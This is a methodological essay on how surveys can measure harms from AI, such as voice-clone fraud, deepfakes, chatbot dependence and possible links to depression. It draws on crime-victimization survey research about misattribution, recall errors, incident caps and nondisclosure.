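Fraud is where these errors matter most for a survey. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that criminal uses of AI-generated content, such as scams, are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited. Suppose a survey asks victims of phone fraud whether the voice was synthetic, and that they do as well as Barrington and colleagues' listeners. Then:

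share reported as AI = 0.608 × true share + 0.326 × (1 − true share)

If scammers really used cloned voices in 10% of the calls, victims would report 35%. If scammers used them in 90%, victims would report 58%. The survey would greatly overstate a rare practice and greatly understate a common one. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true share of 45%, and the equivalent point for other material follows from the same calculation:

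| Material | Study | AI items recognised | Real items taken for AI | True AI share at which the errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 45% |
| Mixed video | Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 46% |
| Video of people speaking | Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 24% | 34% |
| Everyday images | *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | 58% | 20% | 32% |

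A survey that overcounts AI fraud today could therefore undercount it in a few years if cloned voices become common, even if the question and victims' ability to tell cloned voices from real ones stay the same. It would also understate the increase, because if the true share doubled from 10% to 20%, the reported share would rise by only three percentage points.

Analysts could invert the formula to estimate the true share, but an error of three points in the reported share would become an error of nearly eleven points in the corrected one. They would also need recognition rates for the voices scammers were using at the time, measured in people like the respondents. On phones, the accuracy of Kim and Kim's participants fell by about 0.6 of a percentage point with each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age for voices,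 so a correction for one medium may not suit another. If victims do no better than Bhatti and colleagues' listeners, their answers contain no information about the true share.

The laboratory figures may also overstate how well victims can detect AI. Participants in these experiments knew that some of the material was AI-made and were listening or looking for it, whereas a father who believes that his daughter is calling from a police station has had no such warning. In one study in Ramos's review, with only 21 participants, women who knew in advance that they might be talking to a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those who did not.

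### Involvement and causation

A victim who is certain that AI was involved may still be wrong about whether it caused the harm. For example, a program may reject a loan application that any bank clerk would also have rejected. Under the counterfactual test that CSET uses, that rejection is not an AI harm.

Researchers can ask victims what caused the harm (self-attribution), or they can compare the outcomes of people who use an AI system with those of people who don't. Self-attribution works best when the link is direct and obvious, as when someone stops taking a medicine because a chatbot told her to. It works badly for depression or loneliness, which have many causes and develop slowly. A comparison doesn't require anyone to notice the harm or trace it to AI. But it estimates only an average difference between groups, so it can't identify the victims, and the groups may differ for reasons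 unrelated to AI.

### Generative AI and depressive symptoms

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. In April and May 2025 they surveyed 20,847 adults from opt-in panels (pools of people who volunteer to take surveys). They asked how often people used AI and, separately, how often nine symptoms of depression had troubled them in the past two weeks. The symptom answers give a score from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Respondents never had to say whether AI had affected their mood.

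About 10% used AI every day. Of these, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and place of residence, daily users scored about one point higher than people who never used AI. The odds of at least moderate depression, meaning the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, were 29% higher among daily users.

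The survey was cross-sectional, meaning that it measured AI use and mood at the same time, so the raw gap of six percentage points does not show that AI made six in every hundred daily users depressed. At least three explanations fit. Using AI may make people depressed, depressed people may turn to AI for company or advice, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead people both to use AI more and to feel worse. Perlis and colleagues say that their results are consistent with any of these.

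Other details of the results do not settle the matter. The association held for personal use but not for use at work or school, which would be expected if chatting with AI harmed people, but also if unhappy people sought out chatbots. Adjusting for social media use made no difference, which rules out one alternative explanation but leaves the others. People who used AI several times a day scored no higher than those who used it once a day, and this is slight evidence against a simple effect in which more use does more harm.

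Following the same people over time gives better evidence of whether AI use affects mood or mood affects AI use. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, used three survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. It compared the later symptoms of people who had used AI at least several times a week with those of people who had used it less. The frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 of a point less (95% confidence interval from 0.94 less to 0.59 more), so there was no sign of harm on average. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the team concluded that the earlier cross-sectional findings may have come from confounding, in which a third factor affects both AI use and mood.

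This is better evidence than the cross-sectional survey, but a serious weakness is that only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants (16.3%) returned for the follow-up. If people whose depression had deepened were less likely to return, the analysis would have missed them.

An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose frequent use raised the depression score of one user in a thousand by ten points and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by only 0.01 of a point, far too little for this study to detect, but 100,000 of every 100 million frequent users would be affected. For rare and severe harms, asking individuals what happened to them remains the better method, despite the faults of self-attribution.

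The comparison also depends on what counts as use. In *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, overall use of generative AI was not associated with depressive symptoms. But students who used AI to search for information or translate reported slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing help, programming or companionship reported slightly more. These associations are also cross-sectional, so they can't establish whether AI use affects symptoms or symptoms affect AI use. They do show that a null result for overall use can come from averaging associations that run in opposite directions. And if some people who say they never use AI in fact see it in search results, counting them as non-users would tend to shrink any real difference between the groups.

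### Asking about the harm first

One remedy for faulty attribution is to leave AI out of the questions until the respondent has described the harm. For refused credit, an interview might run as follows:

> 1. In the past 12 months, has a lender turned you down for a loan, a credit card or a mortgage?
> 2. What happened as a result?
> 3. Did anyone tell you how the lender reached the decision? What did they say?
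> 4. As far as you know, did a person make the decision, or a computer program, or both? Or don't you know?
> 5. How sure are you, and what makes you think so?

This order brings in people who have never connected their refusal with AI, and it avoids prompting others to look for a way to blame AI. It also makes the interview longer, because the survey collects every refusal, and most of them may have nothing to do with AI. Many respondents will still lack the knowledge to answer question 4 and will say "don't know". The survey should publish the number who do, instead of counting them as unharmed by AI.

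Question 5 records how certain respondents are that AI was involved and their reasons for thinking so, and the reasons are likely to be more useful. Kim and Kim found a moderate correlation between people's confidence in their ability to spot AI and their accuracy, but listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study were often fairly confident when they were wrong. A loan applicant who feels unsure may still have good evidence, such as a letter stating that the lender used automated scoring. An impression that a caller's pauses sounded unnatural is weak evidence even if the respondent is certain, because synthetic voices now pause and say "um" too.

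A second experiment by Barrington and colleagues suggests that it is better to ask victims of voice fraud whose voice they heard than whether it sounded artificial. Listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a clone of the other speaker's voice, they said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time. If a father has since learned that his daughter never called, his statement that "it was my daughter's voice" is therefore much stronger evidence of a clone than "it sounded like a robot". It is still not proof, because the listeners heard strangers in calm conditions, and a frightened parent may mistake any crying voice for his child's.

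Training respondents to recognise AI is less promising. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

### Records and audits

An organisation that made a decision about someone may have a record of how it was made, and a survey could ask respondents for permission to check that record. Suppose 1,000 people report that a lender refused them credit, and 50 of them say that a program decided. The researchers check a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 cases with the lenders and find that a program decided in 150 of them. The estimate of AI involvement is then 75%, give or take six percentage points, instead of 5%. This estimate doesn't rely on respondents' guesses, and the survey adds information that the lenders' files lack about how the refusal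 affected people's lives.

Such a check would be harder than the arithmetic. Some people would refuse permission, and they may differ from those who agree. Lenders may not cooperate, or may not count a simple scoring formula as AI. For visible systems, chatbot companies' logs could correct faulty memories of what a chatbot said. Perlis and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3 million chatbot conversations, in which some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and of withdrawing from others. But logs contain little about what happened after the user closed the app, and scammers do not share their records with researchers.

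For hidden systems, it may be better not to rely on victims to identify the harm. An auditor with access to a welfare agency's files could draw a random sample of refused claims and have experienced officers decide them again without seeing the program's result. If the program had wrongly caused 4% of the agency's 500,000 refusals, about 20,000 refusals would be AI harms, even if no claimant suspected it. The officers would still miss errors caused by false information in the files.

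Auditors without access to a system can test it from outside, for example by sending an employer pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age. A gap in the replies would show that the employer treats older applicants worse, but not whether the software or a recruiter was responsible. The auditors would still need the employer's records to attribute the harm to AI.

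## Dating and counting incidents from memory

A victim who knows that an AI system was involved can still give a survey the wrong answer by forgetting the harm or misdating it. Suppose an interviewer in early December asks a woman about scams since 1 June. In August a caller with a cloned voice tried to cheat her, but she hung up and has since forgotten, so the survey misses that incident. In April another caller took £2,000 from her. If she remembers that call as happening in June, the survey wrongly includes it. Nobody seems to have published a study of how well people date AI harms. The evidence on these errors comes from surveys of crime and household spending, and applying it to AI is inference.

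### Two errors in opposite directions

Forgetting lowers a survey's estimate of how many incidents occurred. The planners of the US crime survey first hoped to ask people about their whole lives, but dropped the idea after trial interviews. Wesley Skogan recounts in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Issues in the Measurement of Victimization* (1981) that people in Washington, D.C., did not remember some crimes until hours, days or even weeks after the interview. When researchers in San Jose interviewed victims identified from police files, 69% of those victimized in the previous three months mentioned the crime, compared with 30% of those victimized ten to twelve months before.

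Telescoping usually raises an estimate. In another part of the Washington research, Census staff picked people who, according to police files, had been victims of crime seven months earlier, and asked them only about the past six months. Respondents still reported about 15% of those crimes. When staff asked about the past 12 months, respondents reported over 20% of the crimes from 13 months earlier.

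People misdate events in both directions, but the errors don't cancel. The usual explanation, which Lee and Carr summarise in *Evaluation of a 12-Month Reference Period in the National Crime Victimization Survey*, is that memory stores dates without systematic bias, but people make larger errors in recalling the dates of older events. Events from before the reference period are older than those inside it, so more earlier events are misdated into the period than events inside it are misdated as earlier. Nothing can be misdated into the period from its recent end, because later events haven't happened yet.

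Sudman and Bradburn, in NORC's *Response Effects in Surveys* (1974), add a social explanation. They suggest that respondents want to do the task well, so when in doubt they give too much information rather than too little. They compare this to crop surveys in which fieldworkers who couldn't tell where a plot ended counted the plants at the edge as inside it. This can't be the whole explanation because, as Skogan points out, people also move events forward within the reference period, which gives the interviewer no extra information. In a Portland study, victims of known crimes dated them an average of 2.2 months too late within a 12-month period.

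Whether a survey ends up too high or too low depends partly on how long a period it asks about. Sudman and Bradburn put both errors into one formula:

reported events ÷ actual events = a × e^(−b₁t) × (1 + log₁₀(b₂t) ÷ t)

Here t is the length of the period, a is the share of events that respondents know about and are willing to mention, b₁ sets how fast they forget, and b₂ sets how badly they misdate. For grocery shopping, with t in weeks, they suggest a = 1, b₁ = 0.10 and b₂ = 4. With these values, people asked about one week would report 44% too many purchases, and people asked about eight weeks would report 46% too few. The errors cancel at about three weeks. The values for crime would be different, and nobody has estimated them for AI harms, but any harm that people both forget and misdate could have a period length at which the total is correct only because the errors cancel.

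### Neter and Waksberg's experiment

A total can be correct by accident even when its parts contain large errors. The classic evidence comes from *A Study of Response Errors in Expenditures Data from Household Interviews* (Neter and Waksberg, 1964), which reports a US Census Bureau experiment on home repairs. Interviewers visited the same households repeatedly. In a bounded interview, the interviewer told the respondent which repairs the household had reported last time, then asked about repairs since then and checked the new answers for duplicates. In an unbounded interview, the respondent had no such reminder.

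When asked about a single month, people in unbounded interviews reported 40% more repairs and 55% more spending than people in bounded ones. Some of that gap may arise because people report less with each repeated interview. If so, the excess falls to 15% for repairs and 39% for spending, which is still large for one month.

Assuming that repeated interviewing had no effect, people in unbounded six-month interviews reported a total number of repairs within 1% of the number from bounded one-month recall, but 20% fewer jobs costing under $10 and 32% more jobs costing $100 or more. They had forgotten small repairs and included large ones from before the six-month period. The figure for large jobs has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so it is much less certain than the figure for small ones.

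If people remember AI harms the way they remember home repairs, a one-off survey would miss many minor ones, such as an afternoon wasted on a chatbot's bad advice, and would wrongly count frightening ones from before the survey period, such as a ransom call using a cloned voice. This would make AI harm look more serious on average than it is. But the analogy may not hold. Skogan found that studies of crime disagreed about whether people forget minor incidents faster, and the Portland study found a weak tendency for people to misremember trivial crimes as more recent more often than serious ones, the reverse of the pattern for repairs.

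### Bounding the crime survey

The Census Bureau tested bounding in July 1971, when it asked 18,000 people about crime in the past six months. In January, interviewers had already asked 12,000 of them about crime. The other 6,000 reported more crime in every category, from 1.2 times as much burglary to 1.9 times as much robbery.

Data from the national survey showed a similar gap. For January to June 1973, people in households new to the survey reported 22.7 violent crimes per 1,000, while people in households already in it reported 16.4. The new households' rates were 39% higher for violent crime and 33% higher for crimes against the household, such as burglary.

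Telescoping probably doesn't explain all of this, since people in their third or fourth interview may also be leaving out incidents to save time. But Skogan argues that the 1973 figures understate what bounding can do, because many of the interviews counted as bounded weren't. The survey follows addresses rather than people, so when a new family moves in, they have no earlier interview, yet the bureau treated the address as bounded.

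Berzofsky, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Potential Survey Error Due to a Panel Design*, found that 31.5% of NCVS interviews were still unbounded in the second half of 2009. Fewer than half of those were first interviews at an address. The rest were mostly with new occupants or people who had missed the previous round.

### What the NCVS does with first interviews

For decades, the survey used a household's first interview only to bound the second. According to *NCVS Methodology*, the first interview set the time frame, and the crimes reported in it did not enter the annual estimates. This gave the second interview a clean boundary, but it was expensive because the bureau had to pay for a first interview with every new household.

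Money was tight in 2006, and the bureau began to count first interviews to keep up the number of respondents. It cut the sample by 16% that year and by another 14% the next, according to the National Academies. To offset telescoping, the bureau now scales down the crimes from first interviews until their rate matches the average rate from the second to seventh interviews. If first interviews produced 40 crimes per 1,000 people and later ones averaged 30, each crime from a first interview would count as three quarters of a crime. The bureau also introduced a new sample and computer-assisted interviewing in 2006, and Tapp and Coen still warn readers not to compare that year's estimates with those of other years.

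Berzofsky and colleagues criticise the adjustment for assuming that people of all ages telescope equally, which their data contradict, and for leaving out the other unbounded interviews, such as those with new occupants. Their most important criticism is that it treats the later interviews as correct, although reported crime keeps falling from one interview to the next. Respondents learn that each yes leads to many more questions, and some may start to say no. Interviewers may also begin to rush.

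When the researchers corrected for both telescoping and this fatigue, their estimates for 2011 to 2013 were about 1.5 to 2 times the published ones, and they concluded that the NCVS probably underestimates crime. That is plausible, but the size of the correction depends on the assumption, which nobody can check, that fatigue causes the decline in reports between interviews. Respondents may instead be learning what the questions mean and giving fewer mistaken reports. Berzofsky and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and say that making no adjustment might be acceptable.

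### How memory errors distort a trend

Memory errors might seem harmless to a trend if people make the same errors every year, but they can distort it even then. Suppose a survey with a six-month reference period measures a harm with 12 true incidents per 100 people. Respondents forget 20% of them, and they move 15% of the previous half-year's incidents into the period. If the rate is steady, the previous half-year also had 12 incidents:

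0.80 × 12 + 0.15 × 12 = 9.6 + 1.8 = 11.4

This is close to the truth. Now suppose that incidents have doubled since the previous half-year, which had only 6:

0.80 × 12 + 0.15 × 6 = 9.6 + 0.9 = 10.5

The true rate and the respondents' memories are the same in both cases, but the survey records fewer incidents because there were fewer old ones for respondents to misdate into the reference period. The table shows such a harm as its rate doubles, levels off and then halves. It starts from a steady rate of 6 and assumes that bounding removes every misplaced incident without causing fatigue.

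| Half-year | True incidents per 100 people | Unbounded survey | Bounded survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.6 | 4.8 |

The unbounded survey shows a rise of 84% when the harm doubled, a further rise of 9% when nothing changed, and a fall of 42% when the harm halved. The bounded survey measures every change correctly, although its level is always 20% too low. In this example, bounding therefore corrects the trend but makes the level less accurate, because it removes an error that had been offsetting forgetting.

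The assumed 15% is not extreme. If incidents occur at a steady rate, it makes the unbounded figure 19% higher than the bounded one, compared with roughly a third higher in the 1973 crime data. The distortion also depends on the growth rate changing. If a harm doubled every half-year, even an unbounded survey would show the correct growth, because the old incidents would double too.

AI harms may be especially prone to this error, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding. Use of a new product can jump within months. If a harm did not exist before the product's launch, respondents have no older incidents to misdate as recent. The survey would then record 9.6 incidents in the first half-year and 11.4 in the second, an apparent rise of 19%, even if the true number stayed at 12. A regulator that introduced a rule between the two surveys might wrongly conclude that it had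 failed.

### Other remedies and their costs

Bounding requires at least two interviews with the same people, so a new survey can't produce a bounded estimate until its second round. Most surveys of AI harm are likely to be one-off studies, which can't use bounding.

A shorter reference period reduces forgetting. *Respondent Strategies for Recall of Crime Victimization Incidents* describes experiments with periods of three, six and 12 months in the US crime survey. The reported rate fell markedly as the period grew. According to the National Academies, a 12-month period cut reported incidents by about 30%, which is one reason the survey kept its six-month period when it was redesigned in the early 1990s.

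A shorter recall period finds fewer incidents per interview. If people asked about 12 months report incidents at a rate 30% lower than people asked about six, a 12-month interview still finds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many. A six-month survey would need 40% more interviews to collect the same number, which could be unaffordable for a rare harm. Telescoping also distorts the count more when the period is short, because the incidents that people mistakenly move into the period from just before it are added to a smaller true total.

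A calendar can help people remember when events happened. In a London survey in the 1970s, interviewers began by asking for the exact dates of holidays, illnesses, births, marriages and changes of job. They could then establish, for example, that an assault happened between a trip to Brighton and a daughter's wedding. Known victims in London telescoped less than victims in American studies, but the surveys also differed in other ways.

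Lee and Carr report strong evidence that calendars help people date long-lasting conditions, such as jobs and periods on benefits, but mixed results for single events such as arrests. They planned a 3,000-interview test of whether a calendar or extra introductory questions could make a 12-month period workable for the NCVS. Calendars take time and give interviewers more freedom. *Comparison of Verbal Behaviors Between Calendar and Standardized Conventional Questionnaires* found that interviewers using calendars offered more useful memory cues, but also asked more follow-up questions that could bias the answers.

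Landmark dates are a cheaper way to help people remember when incidents happened. During trials of the US survey, people seemed to remember January crimes better because they came just after New Year. A survey could ask about harms "since New Year's Day" instead of "in the past six months". But this restricts when the interviews can take place, and a date that is memorable for one group may mean little to another. For example, the release of a new chatbot would be a poor landmark for anyone who doesn't follow AI news.

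Designers can also ask about a longer period first. An interviewer might ask whether anyone had used a cloned voice to cheat the respondent in the past two years, and only then whether it had happened since 1 June. The woman with the April call can mention it in answer to the first question, so she has less reason to report it in answer to the second. The extra question takes time and may tire respondents. Neter and Waksberg found that people asked about six months reported substantially fewer repairs for the latest month than people asked about that month alone. A single lead-in question should reduce reporting less than a full six-month list does, but a designer would have to test that.

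AI harms may be more likely than burglaries to leave a dated record. A respondent could open a chat history, call log or bank statement during the interview and read out the date. In the research that Sudman and Bradburn reviewed, consulting records removed telescoping but recovered few forgotten events. Specific prompts did recover forgotten events, but they didn't reduce telescoping. Using both is therefore attractive, though Sudman and Bradburn found too few studies to say how well the combination works. It would also lengthen the interview, and some people will have deleted the record or won't want to look at it with a stranger on the phone.

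### Counting harms that happen again and again

Dates are hardest to recall when the same thing keeps happening. A woman whose former partner has hit her many times may be unable to describe each assault separately. The National Crime Victimization Survey treats six or more similar incidents within its six-month reference period as a series if the victim can't recall them individually. The interviewer asks how many there were and records the details of the most recent one. The Bureau of Justice Statistics uses the victim's estimate as the count, up to ten.

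Earlier annual estimates left series out altogether, so the count of violence missed some of the most heavily victimized people. Skogan cites evidence that less educated respondents were more likely to report crimes as a series, so leaving series out would also have lowered their measured rate more than other people's.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, the British counterpart of the NCVS, used a lower limit. Until 2019 it counted no more than five incidents in a series. The Office for National Statistics, which is responsible for the survey, argued that the cap stopped a few victims from distorting the figures. An invented sample shows the difficulty. Of 1,000 people, 19 were victims once and one was a victim 60 times:

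| | Incidents counted | Incidents if next year's sample has no such victim |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 79 | 19 |
| Cap of ten | 29 | 19 |
| Cap of five | 24 | 19 |

Without a cap, one respondent's 60 assaults make up three quarters of the incidents, and crime appears to fall by 76% if the next sample includes no one like her. Capping each person's count at five reduces the apparent fall to 21%, but it discards 55 of her 60 assaults. If the real number of such assaults rose from 60 to 100, the capped figure would not change.

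Critics objected that the cap hid domestic violence in particular. In 2015, Sylvia Walby, Jude Towers and Brian Francis reported that removing the cap raised the estimate of domestic violence against women by as much as 70%. In 2019 the statistics office replaced the fixed cap with the 98th percentile, the number of repeat incidents that only about 2% of victims exceed, and revised its earlier figures to match. Estimates rose by 6.4% to 31.6%, depending on the type of violence. The office said overall trends did not change.

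A survey of AI harm would face the same choice if, for example, a man sent his former girlfriend a new sexual deepfake of herself every few days. Its designers would also need a rule for counting copies. If he posted one image and 40 people shared it, the survey could count one incident or 41. A cap limits how much that rule affects the total but doesn't determine which count is right. Publishing prevalence alongside incidence helps, because she is one victim under either rule. A separate figure for people harmed many times would show what the cap removes.

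### Harms without a date

Even a generous cap on the number of incidents counted per person makes no sense for growing dependence on a chatbot. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot on some evenings in January and every evening by April, and by September he has stopped seeing his friends. The harm didn't happen on any particular day. If an interviewer insists on a number, he might say 180, which a cap of ten would reduce to 10, but neither number measures the harm.

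A better question would ask about his present condition, for instance on how many of the past 14 days he avoided seeing someone so that he could talk to the chatbot. He would have to remember little and would hardly need to date anything. To find out how many people are becoming dependent without asking them when it began, a survey could put the same question to the same people twice. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 people met the threshold in June, 400 met it in December, and 220 met it both times. Then 180 people had become dependent and 80 had recovered.

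This design would miss anyone who became dependent and recovered between the two interviews. It would also suffer from fatigue and dropout, as the NCVS does, and people absorbed in a chatbot might be especially likely to stop answering. If a survey can include only one interview, a calendar may be the best substitute. Dependence is more like a period of unemployment than an arrest, so it is closer to the kind of experience that calendars have helped people date.

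## Harms that people do not report or disclose

A victim may remember a harm and its date accurately but choose not to tell anyone. If a woman doesn't report a sexual deepfake of herself to the police or the website, a survey can still count this unreported harm, unless she also leaves it undisclosed by answering no to the interviewer. The amount of undisclosed harm a survey misses is hard to estimate, because victims who answer no look the same in the data as people who were not harmed.

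### Why victims stay away from the police

The table shows the NCVS reporting rates from Tapp and Coen and victims' most important reasons for not reporting in 2006 to 2010, from a Bureau of Justice Statistics analysis. The other victims gave a different reason or couldn't choose a most important one.

| Crime | Police knew, 2023 | Police knew, 2024 | Dealt with it another way | Not important enough | Police would not or could not help | Fear of reprisal or of getting the offender into trouble |
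|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% | 20% | 6% | 13% | 28% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 20% | 13% | 34% | 10% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 31% | 16% | 17% | 22% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | 38% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% | 12% | 27% | 40% | 4% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% | 16% | 26% | 30% | 7% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% | 16% | 31% | 35% | 3% |

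Victims' reasons for not reporting violence may have changed over time. Between 1994 and 2010, the share of unreported violence for which the main reason was that victims believed the police would not or could not help doubled from 10% to 20%.

Some reasons for not reporting a crime to the police may also keep victims from disclosing it in a survey. A man who thought a stolen bicycle too minor to report has no reason to hide the theft from an interviewer, though he may forget it. A woman who didn't report an attack because she feared her attacker may be just as afraid to tell an interviewer, especially if she lives with him. Victims didn't report 46% of attacks by intimate partners and 51% of attacks by strangers, but fear was the main reason for 38% of the unreported attacks by partners and only 6% of those by strangers. A low rate of reporting to the police is therefore a poor guide to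 how much a survey will miss.

People also report harm to someone other than the police. Victims did not report 76% of violent crimes at school to the police, and in half of those cases the main reason was that they had dealt with the crime another way, such as by telling school staff. If a survey asked a schoolgirl only whether she had told the police about a deepfake, it would count the deepfake as unreported even if she had told her head teacher.

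Victims in England and Wales report only about one fraud in eight to the police or to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, according to *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, which relays official survey figures for the year to March 2025. The survey estimate rose by 31% that year, while fraud recorded by the police rose by 1%. Shame probably explains only a small part of the underreporting. The Office for National Statistics found that the victim had no contact with the offender in 79% of incidents. Someone whose card details were stolen has little to be embarrassed about, and may see no point in calling the police once the bank has refunded the money.

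Young victims may be more secretive. Police Professional's *Children a 'significant and growing target' for fraud, report finds* describes research in which 22% of young victims had reported the fraud to Action Fraud and 27% to the police, while many had told no one, not even their bank.

### The San Jose record check

In the early 1970s, the Census Bureau tested what victims tell interviewers by interviewing people the police already knew to be victims. It ran these "reverse record checks" in Washington, Baltimore and San Jose, California, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Surveys* (1987) documents the data from all three. Only the San Jose check included rape. *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims* (1972), published by a forerunner of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports the San Jose results.

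Staff selected 620 victims aged 16 or over from police reports of five types of crime in 1970. In January 1971, interviewers reached 394 of them (64%) and failed to trace most of the rest. The interviewers didn't know where the names had come from, and they used the same questionnaire as an ordinary household survey of the county.

| Crime in the police file | Victims interviewed | Mentioned it to the interviewer |
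|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 104 | 90% |
| Larceny (other theft) | 84 | 81% |
| Robbery | 80 | 76% |
| Rape | 45 | 67% |
| Assault | 81 | 48% |
| Any violent crime by a stranger | 99 | 75% |
| Any violent crime by someone known but not related | 78 | 58% |
| Any violent crime by a relative | 18 | 22% |

Only four of the 18 people attacked by a relative mentioned it. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 48%, but even 48% is far below the share among people attacked by strangers. Similarly, for rape, 84% of women attacked by a stranger mentioned it, compared with 54% of those attacked by someone they knew.

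Fear, shame, loyalty to the offender, or a victim's belief that a fight with her brother wasn't a crime could all produce this pattern, and the record check can't separate these explanations. Forgetting is probably not the main one, because victims were about as likely to mention a crime from the past 12 months as one from the past three months. San Jose's figures fall much more steeply, from 69% for recent crimes to 30% for older ones, because they count only the victims who also placed the crime in the right three-month period.

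The questionnaire did not use the word "rape", because its designers expected accusations of insensitivity and outrage in Congress. It asked about being "knifed, shot at, or attacked in some other way". Of the 30 rape victims who mentioned the incident, five gave details that led analysts to class it as an assault, although the police had recorded all five cases as attempted rapes. Either the police were wrong, or the women had forgotten or held back part of what happened. Fisher's comparison of college surveys suggests that more explicit questions might have worked better.

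### Victims missing from the police files

A record check can only include victims whom the authorities know about. Schneider (1981) points out that how well such a sample represents all victims depends on what share of them the authorities know, how many of those people agree to an interview, and how much they differ from everyone else. For a harm that most victims keep secret, the sample could be very unrepresentative. An invented group of 1,000 victims of sexual deepfakes shows what can go wrong:

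| | Tell the interviewer | Do not tell the interviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not reported | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 victims, 200 went to the police. Only 400 of the 1,000 disclose the harm to the interviewer, including 160 of those 200. A record check would sample only the people in the police files and find that 80% of them disclosed the harm. Analysts who used that rate to correct the survey would estimate 500 victims, half the true total. They would also conclude from the survey that 40% of victims go to the police (160 of 400), when only 20% do. Reporting rates in the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) could also be too high, because its interviewers can ask about the police only when a victim has mentioned the crime.

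A record check for AI scams could start from banks' fraud files. Banks sometimes detect fraud themselves, so their files would include some victims who had not reported the fraud to anyone. No comparable file exists for a woman who finds a deepfake of herself and tells no one.

### Privacy and more chances to answer

People admit more when there is no interviewer. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, describe a study by Kreuter and colleagues that asked former university students about poor academic performance and checked their answers against the university's records. False denials were most common when an interviewer asked the questions by telephone. They were less common, but still frequent, with an automated telephone system or an online form.

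In a home interview, the interviewer can hand over a tablet for the sensitive questions, with headphones for people who find reading difficult. This keeps the answers from the interviewer, but a partner sitting nearby can still read the screen. Researchers have even less control over who is watching during an online survey. They can ask whether anyone else was present and compare the answers of people who were alone with those of people who were not, though people who are never alone may also differ in how much harm they suffer.

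Repeated prompts give people more than one chance to mention a harm. In the 2024 split sample, the old NCVS questionnaire produced a rate of 2.0 rapes and sexual assaults per 1,000 people, while the redesigned one, with more explicit wording and separate examples, produced a rate of 3.2 (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). The 3.2 estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

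The new questionnaire also raised the measured rate of household theft (excluding vehicles) by about a third, from 79.3 to 104.6 per 1,000 households. Few people are ashamed that someone stole from them, so greater willingness to talk may not fully explain either increase. Better reminders probably account for part of both.

The effect of interviewer training is harder to measure. Fisher's two college surveys both used trained interviewers, so they can't show how much difference training makes. A survey could test this by randomly assigning respondents to interviewers with standard training or interviewers with extra training in sensitive topics. Each group would need many interviewers, because a few unusually good ones could otherwise skew the result.

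### Randomized response

Surveys can also disguise each person's answer through randomized response, which Warner introduced in 1965. In one common version, chance determines whether a person answers truthfully. Suppose 6,000 people each roll a die in private before answering whether anyone has cheated them with a cloned voice in the past year. Those who roll a one must say yes, those who roll a six must say no, and everyone else tells the truth.

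On average, 1,000 people will say yes because of the die, 1,000 will say no because of the die, and 4,000 will answer truthfully. If 1,200 people (20%) say yes, about 200 of those answers must have come from the 4,000 truthful people, so the estimated prevalence is 5%:

(0.2000 − 0.1667) ÷ (1 − 0.1667 − 0.1667) = 0.05

Nobody can identify the victims from their answers. The 1,200 people who said yes include 200 victims who answered truthfully and about 50 more among the people whose die roll required them to say yes. A person who said yes therefore has about a 21% chance of being a victim.

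This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With n respondents, the sampling variance is:

- Direct question: 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n = 0.0475 ÷ n
- Randomized response: 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ (2/3)² ÷ n = 0.36 ÷ n

At a prevalence of 5%, the variance per respondent is 0.36 for randomized response and 0.0475 for a direct question, so randomized response needs about 7,600 people to match the precision of asking 1,000 people directly. The difference is larger for rarer harms. At a prevalence of 1%, the sample would have to be about 33 times as large.

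The method also depends on people giving the answer the die assigns, and an innocent person may not want to say yes. If 100 of the 1,000 people who rolled a one said no instead, the estimate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and if 200 did so, it would fall to zero.

Randomized response can estimate how many people in a victimization survey would say yes to a screening question, but the interviewer doesn't know which respondents are victims. She therefore can't ask the follow-up questions that would distinguish a cloned-voice scam from an ordinary one.

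### Methods that create false victims

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. Half of the sample, chosen at random, sees four harmless statements, such as "I have changed banks", and each person says only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus "Someone has made a fake sexual image of me". If the averages are 1.80 and 1.85, the estimated prevalence is 5%. This method is even less precise than randomized response. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 in both halves, a list experiment needs about 84 times as many people as a direct question for the same precision.

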